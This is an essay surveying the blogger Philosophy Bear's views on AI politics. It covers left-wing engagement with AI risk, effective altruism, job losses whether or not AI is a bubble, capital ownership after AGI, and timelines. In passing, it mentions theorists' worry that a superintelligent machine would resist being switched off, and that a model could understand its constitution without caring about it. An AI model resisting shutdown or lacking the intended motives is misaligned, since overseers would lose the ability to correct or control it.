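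Courts have similar protections. Higher courts can overturn a judge's decision, legislators can change the law, and judges usually have to publish their reasons. Published reasons may be a weaker protection than they seem, though. Philosophy Bear points out that machine learning systems have trouble explaining their choices, and wonders whether people, too, mostly invent their explanations afterwards. The larger difference is that judges already have ordinary human motives, while Anthropic has to produce a model's motives through training. A model could understand the whole constitution without caring about it.

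### Why the left should take the risk seriously

None of this is especially left-wing. Philosophy Bear makes the political case across several writings. In the essay against pretending to be unimpressed by AI, Philosophy Bear argues that dismissing the technology won't stop it. *The current AI strategic landscape* sets the public and the experts, who want more caution, against companies and governments. Philosophy Bear compares this to the struggle over climate change and finds the comparison alarming, because such campaigns are slow at best and there may not be enough time.

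For people on the left, this makes AI risk a familiar kind of problem, in which firms profit from a danger that everyone else bears. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, a LessWrong post about an article in the American socialist magazine, makes the economic argument more explicit. As AI systems become more valuable, the companies that build them will be harder to restrain. Many theorists worry that a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off, but corporations are already good at continuing risky activities that other people want them to stop. Someone who doubts that machines would rebel can still accept this argument.

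The comparison with climate change is less exact for the experts. Most climate scientists don't work for oil companies, but many leading AI researchers, including some of those who warn about the risks, work for the companies building the most powerful systems.

Philosophy Bear also sees signs that two groups of critics are coming together. AI ethicists have mostly worked on present harms such as biased software, and AI safety researchers on future catastrophes, and each group has often seen the other as a competitor for attention and money. According to the forum post, the ethicists are taking more interest in safety and the safety researchers in social problems. An alliance would suit the left, which could worry about extinction without dropping its existing complaints about technology companies. However, Philosophy Bear doesn't want AI safety to belong only to the left, and thinks everyone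 will be in a lot of trouble if it becomes a fight between left and right.

Other writers disagree about whether the left is engaging with AI at all. In February 2026 Dan Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer that it had largely refused to and had left the debate to the right. He quoted Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who predicted that the left would come to regard this as "a generational mistake". Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, compares the left's denial about AI today with the right's denial about the climate twenty years ago, and thinks the consequences could be worse this time. A reply to Kagan-Kans, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, takes the opposite view and describes Transformer as an effective altruist newsletter.

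In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan is suspicious of the fears themselves. O'Sullivan argues that technology "prophets" present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. That is a good reason not to let them write the rules, but it isn't evidence that the danger is imaginary, since a company can exploit a real danger as easily as an invented one. Someone who distrusts the companies and someone who fears their products can still both support strict outside regulation.

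Philosophy Bear doubts that argument alone will mobilise the public, and expects that it will take a "breaking event" that upsets existing political loyalties. This would most likely be job loss, though it might be the misuse of AI agents or an unrelated economic crisis. Philosophy Bear argues that campaigners should build their organisations before then. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly argues for starting from what already worries people. It quotes Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the campaign group Humans First, as saying that people who care about immediate economic problems may well "believe in Skynet" too.

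Waiting for a crisis could tempt campaigners to turn down smaller improvements. Sterri and Skjelbred compare this to the old socialist question of whether to oppose reforms that help workers but might make them less inclined to revolt. Philosophy Bear's willingness to settle for less than a pause seems sensible when nobody knows whether the crisis will come before the disaster.

### Effective altruists and rationalists

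The left has often been hostile to the people who have worked on AI risk the longest. Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022) calls effective altruism a repugnant philosophy with nothing to offer movements for global justice. It also objects to the name for seeming to imply that everyone else is ineffective or selfish, and says that socialism is the most effective altruism.

Philosophy Bear is much friendlier to effective altruism. In the "Ask Bear Anything" thread, a reader was wary of the movement's work on AI, and even more wary of the futurist culture around it, and asked for reasons to reconsider. Philosophy Bear replied that the movement's direct effects had been "remarkably good", but called the wider "tech nerd sphere" "quite scary", citing the investor Peter Thiel. Philosophy Bear said effective altruism gives people in that sphere who don't fit in on the left a way to care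 about humanity in general, and doubted that they would become any better without it.

Philosophy Bear was more interested in how to reach effective altruists than in deciding whether the movement is good or bad, and thought the left should compete for support within it. This follows naturally from consequentialism, since a verdict on a movement changes nothing unless someone acts on it. It also fits another answer in the thread, to a reader who asked why people who feel like outsiders sometimes end up believing in rule by an elite and sometimes in solidarity. Philosophy Bear thought that many traits and circumstances were involved, and that changing a few of them could have reversed some of the author's own views. If political views are that contingent, it makes sense to keep talking to people who are still making up their minds.

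The slogan in Current Affairs could even help, because if socialism does more good per unit of effort than anything else, their own principles commit effective altruists to supporting it. The left would have to provide the evidence they would ask for, but discussing that evidence is more promising than arguing about whether the name "effective altruism" is smug.

Someone else in the thread agreed with much of this but criticised longtermism, the view, influential among effective altruists, that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. This person thought longtermism had made AI more dangerous by encouraging people to believe that every delay in building superintelligence wastes the resources of the universe, and to exaggerate other threats, such as asteroids, that a superintelligence might prevent. Longtermists could answer that a vast future is a reason for caution, because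 extinction would lose all of it and a delay only a little. The criticism is about how people have used the idea, and it does show that the movement's good direct effects aren't enough to settle whether it has helped with AI, since its indirect effects could be larger.

Philosophy Bear's documented disagreements with the AI safety movement, which overlaps heavily with the rationalist community, are mostly about strategy. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, Philosophy Bear worries that the movement has concentrated too much on pausing AGI research. Many of its members picture an AGI that rapidly makes itself far more intelligent and kills everyone unless its makers have a mathematically rigorous method of control. Philosophy Bear thinks other outcomes are possible, including one in which AI is nearly safe by default and needs only "a little nudge". Modest measures could then decide the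 outcome, but someone who believes only in the first scenario will see them as a distraction.

Philosophy Bear used Scott Alexander's report on GPT-2 and chess, and began *On sometimes being a grizzly bear* after reading Alexander's review of the book *The Others Within Us*. This shows that Philosophy Bear reads Alexander's blog, but not that the two have had an exchange or that either has changed the other's mind about AI.

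## Job loss, the owners of capital and how soon AI will matter

Philosophy Bear expects job losses to mobilise the public over AI more than argument will. A short post of 24 October 2025 begins "Either the massive investment in AI is a bubble, or it is not", and Philosophy Bear finds it hard to see how AI could avoid causing job losses in either case.

The steps from there to the conclusion are a reconstruction, and the wording isn't the author's:

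1. If the investment is a bubble, it will burst. Spending on data centres will collapse, share prices will fall, and the recession that follows will put people out of work.
2. If it isn't a bubble, AI will earn the enormous returns that investors expect.
3. Returns that large can only come from doing work that employers now pay people to do.
4. So people lose their jobs either way.

The argument is attractive because people can accept it without knowing how good AI will become. It also suggests that the left can warn about both job losses and an AI bubble. LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble, not the apocalypse* criticises Senator Bernie Sanders, who has warned of massive job losses from AI, for allying with people who fear extinction. If Philosophy Bear is right, Sanders has reason to worry about jobs even if the article is right about the bubble.

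### If AI is a bubble

The newsletter Understanding AI points out that the last big boom of this kind, in broadband in the late 1990s, ended in a crash. It expects serious consequences for the whole economy if AI spending suddenly slows. Storm also expects the end of the data-centre boom to be expensive for society in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*.

In a country with 160 million workers, roughly as many as the United States has, a crash that cut output by 0.5% would cost 800,000 people their jobs if employment fell in proportion. If the crash also brought down some lenders and output fell by 3%, 4.8 million people would lose their jobs.

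These are real losses, but employers usually hire again once spending recovers, and governments and central banks can speed up the recovery. The phrase "job loss" covers both a builder laid off in a recession, who can expect to go back to building, and a translator whose whole occupation has disappeared.

The writer Cory Doctorow describes a worse version in Craphound's *The real economic AI apocalypse is nigh* (2025). He thinks that AI can't do most people's jobs, but that its salesmen can persuade employers that it can. Employers then dismiss their staff, the bubble bursts, and the companies that run the models shut them off. By then, the people who knew how to do the work have retired or retrained. This would make the losses from a bubble last longer if employers make this mistake on a large scale and are slow to correct it.

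Companies may also cut jobs during the AI boom to help pay for it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) reports that the technology companies spending the most on data centres have laid off tens of thousands of their own workers, and that some observers think the savings are helping to fund the investment. If those observers are right, spending on AI has led to job losses before AI has replaced any workers or a bubble has burst.

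### If AI is not a bubble

Suppose investors put $2 trillion into AI and want a return of 10% a year. If the systems cost $100 billion a year to run, customers have to pay $300 billion a year. If they cover this entirely by cutting staff who each cost $100,000 a year, at least 3 million people lose their jobs. But if two-thirds of the money pays for work that nobody was doing before, the figure falls to 1 million.

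Some of the spending seems to be of this harmless sort. For *Why isn't AI taking our jobs?*, Newport interviewed small-business owners who used AI heavily, and found them making rough software tools to simplify parts of their work. Newport compared this to the programs he had written for a consulting company as a teenager, and thought it nothing like the arrival of the power loom. The economist Brad DeLong explains in *Yes: AI Is a Bubble* (2025) that some of the largest platforms are spending part of their profits on AI to stop newcomers from taking the rest. That investment can succeed without replacing a single worker, because the return is profit the company would otherwise have lost.

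Higher demand could save jobs too. If a firm has 100 workers making 100 chairs a week, and a machine lets each worker make 25% more, the firm needs only 80 workers to make the same 100 chairs. If cheaper chairs push sales up to 110, it needs 88, and if sales reach 125, it keeps all 100. Whether jobs survive therefore depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. They might buy much more software or legal advice, but probably not much more help with tax returns.

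So the third step of the dilemma is too strong. Replacing workers is the most obvious way to earn such returns, and Doctorow describes it as the source of growth that AI companies are promising investors, but it isn't the only way.

AI could also be a bubble in some respects and not in others. Thornhill (2025), in *AI’s double bubble trouble*, distinguishes an industrial bubble from a purely speculative one and thinks that AI is probably both. In the British railway mania of the 1840s, many investors lost their money, but the railways remained. *Understanding the AI Bubble*, an open letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, finds too little investment in applications but a possible bubble in the infrastructure for training models. Such a mixture might not save jobs, because a crash could be followed by years of automation using equipment bought cheaply from bankrupt companies.

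### Has this happened before?

The dilemma is almost trivially true in one sense, because new technology always destroys some jobs. It is interesting only if the people who lose them can't find others. Polemic Paine (2026), in *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment*, argues from history that they will. In 1790 about nine in ten working Americans farmed, and today fewer than one in fifty do. A farmer who heard this in 1790 would have predicted mass idleness, because he couldn't have imagined dog groomers or phone repairers. Polemic Paine adds that the labourers who dug the railway cuttings could have foreseen the end of the coaching inns but not package holidays or commuter suburbs.

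This is a strong argument against inferring mass unemployment from a list of tasks that machines can do. Slow Boring's *Will AI take your job?* describes a debate in which Jerusalem Demsas and Timothy Lee made the related point that most jobs combine many tasks, so when a machine takes over some of them, workers can spend more time on the rest. The same point weakens the challenge in *bear discovers fire*, whose blogger repeatedly asked AI enthusiasts to name one job the technology could replace and never got an answer. If AI could do a fifth of each of ten clerks' work, it couldn't replace any one of them, but their employer might decide that eight were enough.

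The reply to the historical case is that displaced farm workers moved into work that tractors couldn't do, whereas AGI could do most of the new desk jobs it created. On this view, two and a half centuries of industrial history are a poor guide, and the host of the Slow Boring debate accused economists of relying on them too much. AI could also displace workers faster. Farming's share of American employment fell by less than 0.4 percentage points a year on average. If knowledge work were 40% of employment and AI took half of it in a decade, its share would fall by 2 points a year, more than five times as fast.

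Better Than Random's *Let them eat Nvidia chips* summarises an argument that AGI with robot bodies would let capital replace labour completely, so that owners would have no use for anyone else. Even then, a shortage of computing power might leave people something to do. If an hour of AI time can produce either $500 worth of drug research or $20 worth of bookkeeping, nobody will waste it on bookkeeping while it is scarce, and a human bookkeeper can still earn $20 an hour. But once AI time is plentiful enough to sell for $1 an hour, no employer will pay a person more than about $1 for the same work. People might then still find jobs but be unable to live on the pay.

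The economist David Ricardo saw two centuries ago that machinery could cause unemployment. Liu explains in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* that, for Ricardo, this happens when the extra spending of the capitalists who profit from machinery doesn't create enough work for the people it displaces. If they spend the extra money on more machines, they may create very little work.

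The early evidence favoured the gradualists. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found in October 2025 that the American labour market as a whole had seen no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Philosophy Bear's post came out the same month, so the finding can't show whether the prediction has come true. Companies' explanations of their layoffs are unreliable because crediting AI looks better than admitting they hired too many people during the pandemic, as *AI will not destroy the job market* points out.

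### When capital doesn't need capitalists

Two weeks after the post on the bubble, Philosophy Bear turned from workers to their employers in "Capitalist strategy when capital doesn't need capitalists anymore". The post begins by observing that many people have wondered about labourers becoming redundant but "few have thought about the coming redundancy of capitalists". The argument from this premise has to be reconstructed, with help from other writers on the same question.

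Business owners traditionally decide where money should go and how to run the company, and they hold legal title to it. A sufficiently capable AI could make those decisions better than they do, and the factories would then run well without them. The Ideas Letter's *Automate the C-Suite* draws from this the left-wing conclusion that machines have made executives, boards and the wealthy class itself unnecessary.

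But many owners are already unnecessary. Someone who inherits shares and never attends a meeting still receives the dividends. Redundancy threatens owners only if they must be useful to keep their property, and writers disagree about whether they must.

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a post on the blog *No Set Gauge*, argues that if machines can do the work, society has less reason to care about people who have only their labour to offer, and those who already hold power become more entrenched. In Scott Alexander's summary of part of the argument on Astral Codex Ten, AI would take over founding companies as well as working for them, and everyone would have equally good AI investment advice, so every fortune would grow at the same rate. Someone with $10,000 and someone with $1 million might both become ten times richer, but the second would still have a hundred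 times as much as the first, who could no longer catch up by working.

In an interview in Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), Doctorow gives a reason investors might want this. A company that needs rare expertise today may have to persuade the only pharmacologist in a narrow field to join it. If AI can supply that expertise, the company only needs the money to buy it.

Other writers think the owners of capital are less secure than they seem. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned nearly all the capital, controlled politics and lived on rents. Beren doubts that humans could live off AI's work in this way for long in a competitive economy, even if they owned everything at first. Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, notes that the rich keep their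 position only because the state enforces property rights.

The two sides may be describing different stages. As long as courts enforce contracts and AI systems obey their legal owners, replacing workers makes owners stronger. If the systems also do the work of police, soldiers and officials, power lies with whoever commands them. That might be a government, a few executives of AI companies or, if the control problem goes unsolved, no human. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a milder form of this, in which AGI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, and considers it an unlikely but serious risk.

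Owners who saw this coming could exchange ordinary shares for direct control of AI companies, seek closer ties with the state that protects their property, or try to slow the technology down. They could also spread ownership widely enough that most voters had a reason to defend it, which would be the best option for everyone else.

This prospect would strengthen the moral case for common ownership but deprive socialists of their main source of leverage. Defenders of profit often justify it as a reward for judgement and enterprise, and that defence fails if machines supply both. But workers have usually won concessions by threatening to stop work, and an employer who doesn't need them loses nothing if they strike. Villarreal (2026), in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, also expects AGI to open a new phase of class struggle, and accepts that there is an AI bubble but doesn't see it as a reason to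 doubt that AGI is coming.

Some defenders of markets see no problem here. *But what if AI and the robots do take all our jobs?*, from the Adam Smith Institute, argues that everyone would be as rich as Croesus. That would be true on average, but an average doesn't show how income is divided. According to Trammell, the share of income that goes to owners of capital in developed countries has historically varied between 20% and 40%. Suppose it is 30% of a national income of 100, so that workers receive 70. If AI doubles income to 200 but raises capital's share to 90%, workers receive 20, so people who live on wages are far poorer even though the country is twice as rich.

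### Remedies and career advice

Philosophy Bear proposes mainly political remedies: a pause on AGI, or at least smaller safety measures, and early organising. A pause would protect wages for a time, but none of the proposals would replace lost wages.

In the "Ask Bear Anything" thread, the reader frightened by the pieces on jobs was considering a certificate in computer repair. Philosophy Bear thought AI might even increase demand for people who work on computers with their hands, and suggested leaning towards jobs with a manual component, other things being equal. The author added that it was better to try than not to, since experience in an industry that later collapses is still better than none. Philosophy Bear also told the reader not to live in fear, because tens of millions of people would face the same problems.

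Manual work is a reasonable guess while software improves faster than robots. But the reply doesn't mention that if many office workers retrain as electricians, electricians' pay will fall, and former office workers will have less money to spend on rewiring their houses. The reminder about tens of millions of people is consoling, and it also fits the author's politics, because governments find it hard to ignore a misfortune that many voters share.

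### How soon

Philosophy Bear is vaguer about timing than about jobs. In the same undated thread, someone who appears to be Philosophy Bear wonders what will change "as the imminence of AGI begins to dawn on more people", and how they will see those who tried to prepare. The remark implies that AGI is close but gives no year, so later events could support it but never quite refute it.

Evidence about AI capabilities has supported this view. In November 2026, the evaluator METR reported that public models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. Polemic Paine reports that Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, thinks AI might match the top specialists in nearly all fields by late 2027. Lin expects nearly everyone to become permanently unemployable, with manual workers following when enough robots have been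 built.

AI capability and employment can change at very different speeds, though. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten started from another reader's forecast of a 25% chance that by 2027 AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge jobs. After allowing for the time employers would take to adopt it, the commenter put the implied chance of AI replacing half of those jobs by 2030 at only one in sixteen. METR's results make the 25% look less bold than it once did, but they measure what AI can do, and the commenter's estimate also depends on how quickly employers adopt it.
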